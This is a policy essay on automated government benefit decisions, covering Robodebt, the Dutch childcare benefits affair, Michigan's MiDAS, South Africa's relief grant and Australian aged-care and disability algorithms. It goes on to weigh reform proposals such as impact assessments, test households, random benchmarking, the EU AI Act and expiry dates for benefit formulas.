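Her $13,000 for the year averages $500 a fortnight. On that figure, she should have received $200 less in each of the 13 fortnights when she was claiming, so the department demands $2,600 that she does not owe. Averaging would have done no harm if she had earned a steady $500 a fortnight all year, but unemployment benefits mainly go to people without steady jobs. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the later Royal Commission, points out that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

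In late 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required the department to use people's actual fortnightly income. A February 2015 briefing advised ministers that the plan would need new legislation, but by 3 March the cabinet proposal stated that no new legislation was needed. The proposal did not mention income averaging, and it falsely stated that the government would assess income as before. The cabinet approved a package of measures that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

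The tribunal should have been the next check, but it did not publish its first-level decisions. Appeals would have led to published rulings at the next level, but the government did not appeal the cases it lost. Other claimants and their lawyers therefore had little to cite. The scheme ended only when people sued in the Federal Court. In November 2019, the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared her debt unlawful. That month, the government also stopped raising debts from averages alone, and claimants began a class action.

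By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging.

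A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes the commission as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm" the scheme did. The inquiry also published thousands of documents, many of which the government had not handed over in the class action. Claimants used them to reopen a 2021 settlement of about $112 million, arguing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was.

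In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. After deducting the $35 million Beach awarded to the company that financed the litigation, the compensation averages about $3,500 each. People who had money taken from them can accept a fixed $1,750. They can also ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Some relatives of people whose deaths were linked to a debt can claim too. In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* listed fixed payments as expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individual payments in mid-2028.

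The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above the savings ministers expected. Because both sides settled, no court has tried the claim that officials knowingly broke the law, though Beach called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a harsh repayment rule turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. Many accounts attribute the harm to the algorithm used to select claims for checking. The algorithm did discriminate, but selecting claims was its only role, and officials applied the repayment rule to families whether or not it had flagged them.

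The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance to cover part of the cost, and parents pay the rest. Suppose a year's care costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 80%, or €8,000. A mother should pay the other €2,000 but has proof of paying only €1,500. A proportionate rule would give her 80% of the €9,500 she can account for, or €7,600, so she would repay €400. The tax authority instead read the law as all or nothing and demanded the whole €8,000 back. Families who had claimed for several years could owe tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused ordinary payment plans to parents they accused of serious negligence or intent.

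The risk model scored applications for the chance of an error and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff, who saw the score but not the reasons for it. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

Officials suspected other families without using any model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they all used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. A perfectly fair model would not have helped them, and any parent with a missing receipt would still have faced a demand to repay the full amount.

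The courts failed as a check for years. The Council of State, which ordered the government to open its AERIUS nitrogen software to scrutiny in 2017, kept accepting the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. It then held that the law had always allowed proportionate repayment, and later acknowledged that it had taken too long to change its position. By then, a lawyer, two journalists and a few members of parliament had exposed much of the affair. A parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

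Victims receive at least €30,000 each, and the state has cancelled many of their debts. By 2025 roughly 69,000 parents had applied and more than 40,000 had qualified, so the basic payments alone come to over €1.2 billion. Many parents can claim more for their actual losses, and their children receive separate payments. The government first set aside about €500 million, but the total cost has passed €7 billion.

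### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records and, for almost two years, could issue a fraud finding without any official looking at the case.

MiDAS made a mistake much like Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in six weeks and then lost his job appeared to have earned $400 a week, even in the seven weeks when he claimed benefits and truthfully reported no wages. The system then sent him a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account he no longer had reason to open. If he did not answer within about ten days, it treated this as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so an alleged overpayment of $2,000 became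 a debt of $10,000 before interest.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. An early review of 22,427 automated cases produced the often-quoted error rate of 93%. A fuller review found that about 34,000 of 40,195 fully automated findings, or 85%, were wrong. In another 22,589 cases where staff had taken some part, the error rate was about half that, at 44%, which is still very bad for accusations of fraud.

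Notice failed as a check on the system. People could appeal, but many first heard of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the appeal deadline had passed. The agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants and a union sued in federal court. A 2017 settlement of that suit required the agency to review past findings. In a separate case, *Cahoo*, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that claimants could sue individual officials for violating due process.

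In *Bauserman* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violating the due process clause of the state constitution. The state settled the case for $20 million later that year, nine years after MiDAS began.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays R370 a month (about US$23), little more than half of what the country's statistics office considers enough for food alone. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes how regulations in 2022 made applications online-only and often treated the computer's decision as final. The system checked government databases and looked for deposits in applicants' bank accounts.

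The income check could count any deposit as income. If a woman's cousin sent her R700 to buy school shoes for his daughter, the check would count it as her income, and she could lose the grant. She could appeal only online, which was little help if she had no phone or data.

Around 16 million people received the grant at the start, but only 5.6 million did by 2022, although the government had estimated a target group of 18.3 million. Not all of the 10.4 million who dropped out were wrongly refused, since the first figure dates from the lockdowns and the rules changed in between. But it is hard to explain such a large fall by people finding work, in a program for a third of the population.

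The government had set out its method in regulations rather than hiding it in software. In January 2025 South Africa's High Court declared several of those regulations unconstitutional, including the ones that authorized the automated bank and database checks. It found that the application process affected the rights to equality and social security, which the country's constitution protects directly. The court did not hold that all automated decisions are unlawful.

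The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for 25 August 2026. Even if the government loses, somebody will have to decide what counts as income. A stricter definition of "deposit" would require better data or an official who can ask about a deposit from a cousin.

### An algorithm for aged care

Australia has since automated decisions about care, where a mistake can leave someone without help to wash or eat. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much home care the government will fund for an older person. It uses answers that an assessor collects in an interview and records in the Integrated Assessment Tool. A second algorithm sets the person's priority. As with the Arkansas home-care algorithm, the professional who met the applicant cannot change the result.

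Unlike Robodebt, the Integrated Assessment Tool has a basis in statute. According to emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials must classify people by methods set out in the rules. But the government gave conflicting accounts of how much freedom assessors would have. HelloCare (2025) found that official guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust the tool's results, and that the software had override buttons. Officials have since told a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That budget came out in May 2024, so the guidance still allowed overrides a year after the government had decided to end them.

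Even if the tool follows rules and is not artificial intelligence, as the department insists, those rules may still be bad. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reported in June 2026 that an outside organization had examined the data used to train the algorithm. Analysts therefore seem to have fitted at least some of its numbers to past cases, as Idaho's analysts did for the state's disability budgets. No independent clinicians had checked whether the results gave people enough care.

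Nobody has published an error rate. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold. This is a warning sign, but any unpopular new system might see a similar rise. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the things that are often speeding up older people's decline.

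Much of 2026 went on arguing about the override:

- By early July the Senate had passed an opposition bill to restore it, against the government's votes. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the minister promised a mechanism of the government's own instead.
- In August the department let assessors reopen an assessment and amend the answers. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes the industry's word for this, a "workaround". If every answer is already correct, an honest assessor has nothing to amend.
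- On 6 October the department published information about the classification algorithm.
- On 26 October the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably.
- In late November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*.

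The Ombudsman's report, summarized in EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), is the most careful of these criticisms. The Robodebt inquiry had recommended that agencies publish their algorithms and explain automated decisions in plain language, and that a separate body audit such decisions. The Ombudsman found that the department had followed neither recommendation. It was also unclear whether outside experts could reproduce anyone's result from the newly published material. The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct.

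The department defended itself by pointing to 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials had used earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

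### Computed disability budgets

A larger change is coming to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which had 774,456 participants in March 2026. Planners and tribunals now consider whether each kind of support is reasonable and necessary for the person. Under the new method, an assessor will score the person's needs, and a calculation set out in rules will turn the assessment into a total budget. The Guardian first reported from an internal briefing that a computer program would generate the plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them.

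Participants keep a limited right of appeal, so the government is partly right that they keep the right and critics are partly right that they lose it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) says that the tribunal can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the official applied the budget rules correctly, and can order a new assessment. But the tribunal has to follow the same rules as the official.

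Suppose a man needs support costing $55,000 a year, but the method gives him $40,000 based on an accurate assessment. The tribunal can check the assessment and the arithmetic, find both correct, and leave him $15,000 short. CathNews, citing the Guardian, reported that agency executives had described a similar limit to senators, confirming that most participants could no longer appeal externally against their total funding.

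Participants noticed the problem early. In consultations described in the department's *New framework planning* (2026), they said they did not understand how assessment scores would turn into budgets, and asked who would check the computer systems.

Parliament passed another NDIS law on 19 August 2026. It permits automated decisions and lets the minister reduce funding for whole groups of supports. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) reports that the government wanted to cut average spending per plan from about $31,000 to $26,000 and the number of participants to around 600,000. The computed budgets have been delayed from mid-2026 to April 2027.

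The first cuts came before them. Since 1 October the agency has been reducing budgets for social participation and daily living skills as it makes or reassesses plans. The NDIS's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) tells participants that the change "isn't a reviewable decision", although those who need 24-hour support can ask for a variation. Ministers chose these cuts, not an algorithm, but a participant who objects to them is in the same position as one who objects to a formula.

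### How often people get it wrong

The department's case for a standard method is that planners collect information in different ways, reach inconsistent decisions and cause disputes. Research on US disability insurance supports the general point that human decisions can be inconsistent. In a 2013 paper, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated that 23% of applicants were borderline cases, whose result depended on how strict an examiner they happened to get. A fixed method would remove that kind of luck, though it could be consistently too strict.

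Errors in amounts are common too. In the 2024 fiscal year, USDA estimated that states overpaid 9.26% of food benefits and underpaid 1.67%. The combined rate ranged from about 3% in South Dakota to about 25% in Alaska. These figures leave out small errors and include mistakes by households as well as caseworkers. States already use software for the arithmetic, and most errors come from wrong facts, such as who lives in the household or what they earned last month. Better data links could prevent many of these errors, which is a legitimate argument for automation that Robodebt's designers also made.

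Comparing software with caseworkers means looking at the pattern of their errors as well as the number. Suppose a million people claim a benefit. Caseworkers get 10% of the amounts wrong in scattered ways, while software gets 3% wrong, always for people with irregular pay. The software makes 70,000 fewer errors, but the 30,000 people affected get the wrong amount every month, and a second official who uses the same software will not notice the error. Once somebody finds the fault, though, the agency can correct all 30,000 cases at once, whereas it would have to reopen every file to find the caseworkers' 100,000 mistakes.

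Automation can also prevent people's benefits from being calculated at all. Starting in 2007, Indiana replaced local caseworkers with call centers and online forms in some counties before others. Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer found that, a year later, enrollment in the automated counties had fallen by 15% for food benefits and 24% for cash welfare. An error rate that covers only people in the system would not reflect this decline.

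Evidence on overrides is mixed. Michigan's 44% error rate shows how little it can help to involve an official. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child-protection tool to display some wrong risk scores, and a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. The staff had other information about the families and the authority to act on it. Australia's aged-care assessors also have other information about the people they assess, but they lack the authority to act on it.

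### What applies to an optimized formula

Some of these failures have little to do with how a government finds its formula. Treating an unopened message as proof of fraud would be wrong under any formula, and a nationality score is used to select cases, not to calculate amounts.

Robodebt's averaging is a more direct warning, because an optimizer often learns from yearly tax records too. Suppose a woman claims the same $600-a-fortnight benefit all year, earning $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest. The formula pays her $150 in each working fortnight and $600 in the others, or $9,750 in all. A simulator given only her yearly income treats her as earning a steady $500 a fortnight and predicts $10,400. The optimizer would then compare formulas using payments that people like her would never receive. The pay-date defect in Universal Credit arose from a similar mismatch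 between when people were paid and the periods the computer used.

The objective function can also hide errors. Robodebt's planners counted recovered debts as savings, so an invented debt of $2,600 improved the forecast as much as a real one. An optimizer set to maximize recoveries would favor averaging for the same reason. One set to minimize overpayments might well favor the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, which recovers €8,000 where a fair rule recovers €400. Both results could occur without a bug or a biased dataset.

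People who appealed their Robodebt debts could win because income averaging had no legal basis. But a tribunal would have to apply an optimized formula that a government had properly adopted, as it will have to apply the NDIS method.

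## Proposals for making formulas open to challenge

When a tribunal has to apply the formula, a claimant can win only if somebody changes it. Reformers have suggested ways to make such changes easier at every stage, from before the optimizer runs to years after the formula has underpaid people. They designed most of these proposals for AI that helps decide individual cases, and several would not cover an optimizer that officials run once to find a general rule.

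### Before the agency adopts a formula

Canada has required impact assessments since April 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must assess an automated decision system and publish the result before using the system. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as peer review and a final decision by a person.

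The questionnaire takes few resources, but officials score their own systems, and there is little evidence that it prevents wrong decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, lists challenges with the directive's scope, explanations, peer review and timing of publication, which include most of its main safeguards.

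The directive might also not cover an optimizer. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that make or support decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) limits the directive to systems in production. A department that ran an optimizer once to find a withdrawal rate of 58% could argue that the search met neither condition. The software that applies the rate would probably need an assessment, but only after the rate had become law.

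Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger would intervene earlier, when an agency buys a system. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), they argue that agencies buy machine-learning systems as if they were ordinary supplies, which leaves vendors to decide what a system should predict and which mistakes are most important to avoid. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat these choices as policy and make them openly, with technical advice and public participation.

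It can be hard to tell policy from technical detail. USDA's price groups for food looked like a detail, but they had a large effect on the food benefit. A workable test would be to vary each setting within a reasonable range and treat it as policy if anyone's benefit or tax changes by more than, say, 2%. The agency would have to run these tests before it consulted the public, which would take time but need no new law.

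*Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* (Ascher and Lewis, 2026) argues that US law already sets minimum standards for an agency that uses AI to make rules. Under those standards, the agency must explain how it chose and tested the tool and why it trusts the results, and officials must do substantial work on the rule themselves. The paper responds to a plan by Elon Musk's government efficiency team that allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal to repeal a rule, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

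They write about language models, but they draw the duty to explain from older cases on mathematical models, so it fits an optimizer at least as well. So does their concern that a machine may be unable to question its instructions. If a commenter argues that the agency should measure how poor families are instead of counting how many are poor, an official has to respond, because rerunning the search with the old objective function would not address her argument.

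Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and do not say how much human work is enough. Twelve minutes of work is plainly too little for most rules, but an official could spend a week on the results and still overlook a badly chosen price cut-off.

Both standards depend on good records. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* allows agencies to destroy some "intermediary" AI records once they have created the next record. An agency might treat its rejected runs as intermediary, although material it relied on for a decision may have to be kept longer. A rule requiring a log of every run would remove the doubt at very little cost. The agency could keep the log while the formula is in force and for six years afterwards, the usual time limit for suing a federal agency.

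### Code that anyone can run

When an agency adopts a formula, it could publish a program that calculates awards, along with a set of invented test households and the correct amount for each. The set should include awkward cases, such as a woman whose employer sometimes pays her twice in one month. Claimants could use the program to check their own awards, and outside experts could check whether the agency's payment system calculates the correct amounts for the test households. If the formula is an opaque model, nobody can say what the correct amounts are, but experts could still use the test households to check whether nearly identical households get very different amounts.

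In 2016 France's tax authority released the source code of its income tax calculator. Researchers later found that part of the program was missing, so nobody outside the authority could use the published code to calculate a full tax bill. For *Catala* (2021), Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko worked closely with lawyers to translate part of France's family benefits law into a program, and found a bug in the official implementation. Releasing code therefore helps much less if outsiders can't run it, and rewriting a formula independently can expose mistakes that its owners missed.

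When a private company owns the software, the agency needs the right to access and test it. The Canadian directive (Government of Canada, 2021) requires departments to keep this right for proprietary systems. Many US agencies lack it because they buy AI on ordinary commercial terms.

If the agency also publishes its optimizer and simulated households, outsiders can look for a better schedule. US agencies must already answer significant comments, and they would find it hard to dismiss a rival schedule with a higher score. But outsiders might exploit the simulator's mistakes, deliberately or not. For example, if simulated parents never cut their working hours, a benefit withdrawal rate of 90% may look excellent. Testing proposed schedules on data the agency held back would expose those that only suit one sample of households, but it would not correct a false assumption about how parents behave.

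### Checks while the formula is in use

David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho proposed "prospective benchmarking" in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020). The agency would set aside a random share of cases for staff to decide without the tool, then compare their decisions with the tool's. If the decisions differ, the agency would have to find out why. Because the cases are chosen at random, the comparison would include people who never appeal.

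Idaho officials never counted how many people the state's Medicaid budget tool underpaid, but they could have used this method to estimate the number. Suppose reviewers had reassessed 400 randomly chosen participants and found that 48 budgets, or 12%, were too low. The true figure would then probably have been between 9% and 15%. At $300 each, the reviews would have cost $120,000, less than a third of the value of the plaintiffs' lawyers' work to expose the tool's faults in court.

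The main objection to checking a formula against staff decisions in a sample of cases is that, where the two differ, the staff may be wrong and the formula right. Having two staff members decide each case separately would help, because it would show how often staff disagree with each other. Treating people in the sample differently might also seem unfair, but the agency could pay them the staff's amount or the formula's, whichever is higher.

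A formula for care budgets can be benchmarked against the budgets nurses would set by their own judgment, but no caseworker can say from experience whether a withdrawal rate should be 55% or 58%. To test a rate, the agency would have to keep a random group on the old formula and compare how much people in each group work and earn. Finland did something similar in 2017 and 2018, under a special law. It paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found work, and compared them with others on the usual benefits. In the main period studied, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, though a change in the benefit rules partway through makes the cause uncertain. A trial like this can test a simulator's assumptions about behavior, but it takes years.

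Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, expects more from an agency's internal rules than from courts or legislatures, because courts see only occasional cases and focus on individual mistakes, and legislatures cannot foresee which safeguards a system will need. He points to US disability insurance, where repeated reforms and lawsuits did little to make decisions more accurate and internal management did more. He also thinks keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough unless the agency specifies how that person should use the algorithm's results.

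The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets such rules for US federal agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires extra care with "high-impact" AI. According to ML Strategies (2025), this includes AI whose output is the basis for decisions about access to housing, employment and other programs. Agencies must test it before use and, as the National Law Review reports, offer remedies or appeals to the people it affects. If an agency cannot reduce the risks properly, it must stop using the system. This definition could cover an optimizer that sets a benefit rate, although it more naturally fits a system that decides individual claims. The memorandum does not govern the states, which run Medicaid and food benefits.

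Agencies have a lot of freedom in applying these rules to themselves. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office said some uses of AI in evaluating job applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category. Two months later, the Department of Homeland Security let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its own AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Under M-25-21, agencies must publish and justify their waivers of the high-impact rules, so critics can dispute the reasons given. But claimants generally cannot sue to enforce such a memorandum. Haim may be right that internal rules do more good than lawsuits when managers believe in them, but an agency under pressure to save money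 can relax those rules.

### The EU's delayed duties

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the American memorandum, is binding law, and it classes many benefit systems as high-risk. Their makers and users must manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and provide human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems in use before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

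The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain which benefit systems are high-risk under the AI Act. A system that calculates someone's unemployment benefit is high-risk even if it only advises a caseworker. So is one that distributes limited hours of home care, as the Arkansas algorithm did. Tax remission is outside the category because it is not a benefit "as such". The Act could therefore protect a family when an AI system calculates its child benefit, but not when one calculates a tax reduction worth the same amount.

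An optimizer that sets the general formula is probably outside the high-risk category too. It may well be covered by the Act, because the European Union's 2026 amendments list systems based on "search and optimisation" as a type of AI. But the high-risk category concerns the eligibility of a "natural person" and the benefits that person receives, and an optimizer that returns 58% does not evaluate any individual. Software that applies the 58% might not count as AI, since the Act is not aimed at programs that only follow rules written by people. The Act's strictest duties would therefore fall mainly on opaque models.

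Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The article, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, requires the agency to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The GDPR's similar right covers fully automated decisions, while Article 86 also covers decisions by a caseworker who relies on a model's suggested amount.

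The Article 86 right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments did not postpone it. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the classification rules among those delayed until December 2027. An agency could argue that no benefit system is legally high-risk until then, so it has nothing to explain. Claimants can reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted that result. Until a court decides, claimants would be wise to rely on the GDPR as well.

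### After people have lost money

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), sort rights to contest a decision into four types, based on whether the law spells out the steps in detail or only sets a general standard, and whether it guarantees only a procedure or also says when the person must win. Britain's Article 22C, which provides for human intervention and a way to contest the result, sets a general standard and guarantees only a procedure. US credit card law is much more detailed, requiring a card company to acknowledge a billing complaint within 30 days and resolve it within 90, and barring it from collecting the disputed amount in the meantime.

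A benefits law could borrow those details by requiring the agency to show its calculation within 30 days or pay the amount the claimant says is right until it does. This would help people whose earnings are recorded wrongly and put pressure on agencies that use opaque models, because they cannot easily show how they calculated a payment. It would also encourage false claims unless the agency could later recover the money. But few underpaid people appeal, and even the strongest individual right would not change the 58%.

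A group challenge can correct a formula for everyone. In *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the US Supreme Court struck down the test for children's disability benefits because it denied children the individual assessment that adults received. Because the case was a class action, the government had to reopen hundreds of thousands of children's claims. Class actions need lawyers with money and time, and defendants often contest whether the claimants' cases are similar enough to combine. Claims of underpayment caused by one formula are unusually easy to combine because the same mistake affects every claimant. A legislature could make group challenges simpler by letting an ombudsman or a claimants' charity refer a formula to a tribunal, whose ruling would bind the agency in every case.

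The agency could then repay people automatically. From 2021 Britain's welfare department searched its records for pensioners it had underpaid, many of them married women and widows, and paid them more than £700 million. The search took several years, and some pensioners had died by the time officials reached their files. Recalculating payments from a published formula should be much quicker, provided the agency has kept the old earnings data.

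British law also limits the cost to the government. Under section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, when a court finds that officials have misread a benefit law, other claimants generally get the corrected amount only from the date of the ruling. This protects the budget from large unexpected bills. However, an agency also saves money for as long as it can delay the first ruling against it. Automatic repayment would remove the incentive to delay, but it would make agencies more reluctant to admit a mistake, so someone outside the agency should be able to order repayment.

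### Expiry dates and a bill in Congress

An expiry date makes the government justify its formula again even if nobody sues, but its value depends on what an extension requires. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on buying language models, lapses after two years "unless the Director of OMB provides otherwise". The director could apparently extend it without new evidence. Extending a benefit formula should require a new comparison of predicted and actual results. The law must also specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline, because claimants will still need their payments. The safest default would be to keep paying the old amounts, adjusted for prices.

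Legislatures can abandon these deadlines too, as Congress did in 2025 with the five-yearly re-evaluation of the Thrifty Food Plan.

The *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026* (H.R. 9125), a U.S. House bill, includes a similar duty to review. It would let a federal agency regulate algorithms that are likely to contribute materially to violations of a law the agency enforces. The agency would have to review each of its rules within three years and then at least every five years, and repeal or amend any that no longer fit. The bill defines algorithms broadly enough to include ordinary software that applies a published formula. The federal health department could probably use the power against a state whose care algorithm was likely to break Medicaid law. In doing so, it would have to consider whether its rule might disrupt people's benefits and, where practicable, reduce the disruption.

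Representative Sara Jacobs introduced the bill on 3 June 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January 2027. Australia's bill to restore assessors' power to override the aged-care algorithm would do more for individual claimants, but a Senate committee was still calling for legislation in late November.

### The case against more procedure

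Every extra step takes time, and people can lose money while they wait. USDA rushed its 2021 re-evaluation of the Thrifty Food Plan and explained it badly, but under the original timetable the higher benefit might not have started until October 2022, a year later than it did. That delay would have cost a family of four on the maximum benefit about $1,740.

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, an American law professor, makes the general argument that procedures tend to protect the status quo, which may itself be unjust, and give well-organized groups more chances to block change. The evidence for the second point is fairly good. In a 2006 study of US rulemaking, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that business commenters had more influence on final rules than other commenters. The same researchers found less support for the idea that procedure has stopped rulemaking,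 since agencies still issue many rules, often quickly.

Delay can protect claimants when a new formula cuts benefits, as the Arkansas algorithm did. This suggests that increases should start at once and be reviewed afterwards, while cuts should wait for the review. An optimized formula complicates this because it usually contains both increases and cuts. For example, the schedule that gives 990,000 households £5 more a month also takes £400 a month from each of another 10,000. The government could pay the gains immediately and protect the losers during a six-month review, but this would cost £24 million more than applying the whole schedule at once. That may be worth paying, but the government would have to budget for it from the start.

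Bagley's objection is strongest against proposals that require steps before a formula is adopted. It is weak against test households, a log of runs or random checks, because these need not delay the first payment.

### One schedule through the whole sequence

Suppose a state uses an optimizer to redesign a family benefit with a maximum of $1,000 a month. The search returns a work allowance of $520 and a withdrawal rate of 58%. The state makes eight mistakes along the way:

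| Mistake | Proposal most likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| The objective function counts children below the poverty line, so the search neglects the poorest | Treating the objective as policy and debating it before the search |
| Officials tried six objectives until one gave the rate they wanted | A log of every run |
| The simulator uses old rent figures, and 10,000 families get $50 a month too little | Published data or, failing that, a group challenge with automatic repayment |
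| The payment software uses an allowance of $502 | Test households |
| The rules count wages in the month they arrive, even if two paydays fall in the same month | Test households with irregular paydays |
| Parents cut their hours more than the simulator predicted | A random group kept on the old formula |
| An employer's payroll feed reports $1,400 for a woman who earned $1,200 | An individual right to contest the amount |
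| Wages rise for years while the allowance stays at $520 | An expiry date |

The swapped digits in the allowance cost most working parents $10.44 a month, a loss that few would notice and even fewer would appeal. Testing the software on a household with earnings of $1,200 would reveal the mistake before the first payment, because it would return $595.16 instead of $605.60.

The payday problem costs more. A parent who earns $1,200 a month should get $1,211.20 in benefits over two months. If both months' wages arrive in the first month, she gets nothing for that month and $1,000 for the next, a loss of $211.20. The software would match the published formula exactly, so the test would catch this problem only if somebody asked whether the formula's result was sensible.

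Canada's questionnaire might prompt officials to look for several of these mistakes, but it would not find any of them by itself. The EU's high-risk duties would probably not apply, because the state uses a published formula rather than an opaque model. Using the old rents is the most expensive mistake to leave uncorrected, at $6 million a year. A tenants' group with access to the data could find it during the consultation.

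None of these proposals would reliably help parents who never apply because the form is too long or they have no internet access. They have no award to contest, they may be missing from the agency's data, and a random sample of claims would leave them out. To find them, the state would have to compare its list of claimants with a survey of everyone who might qualify.
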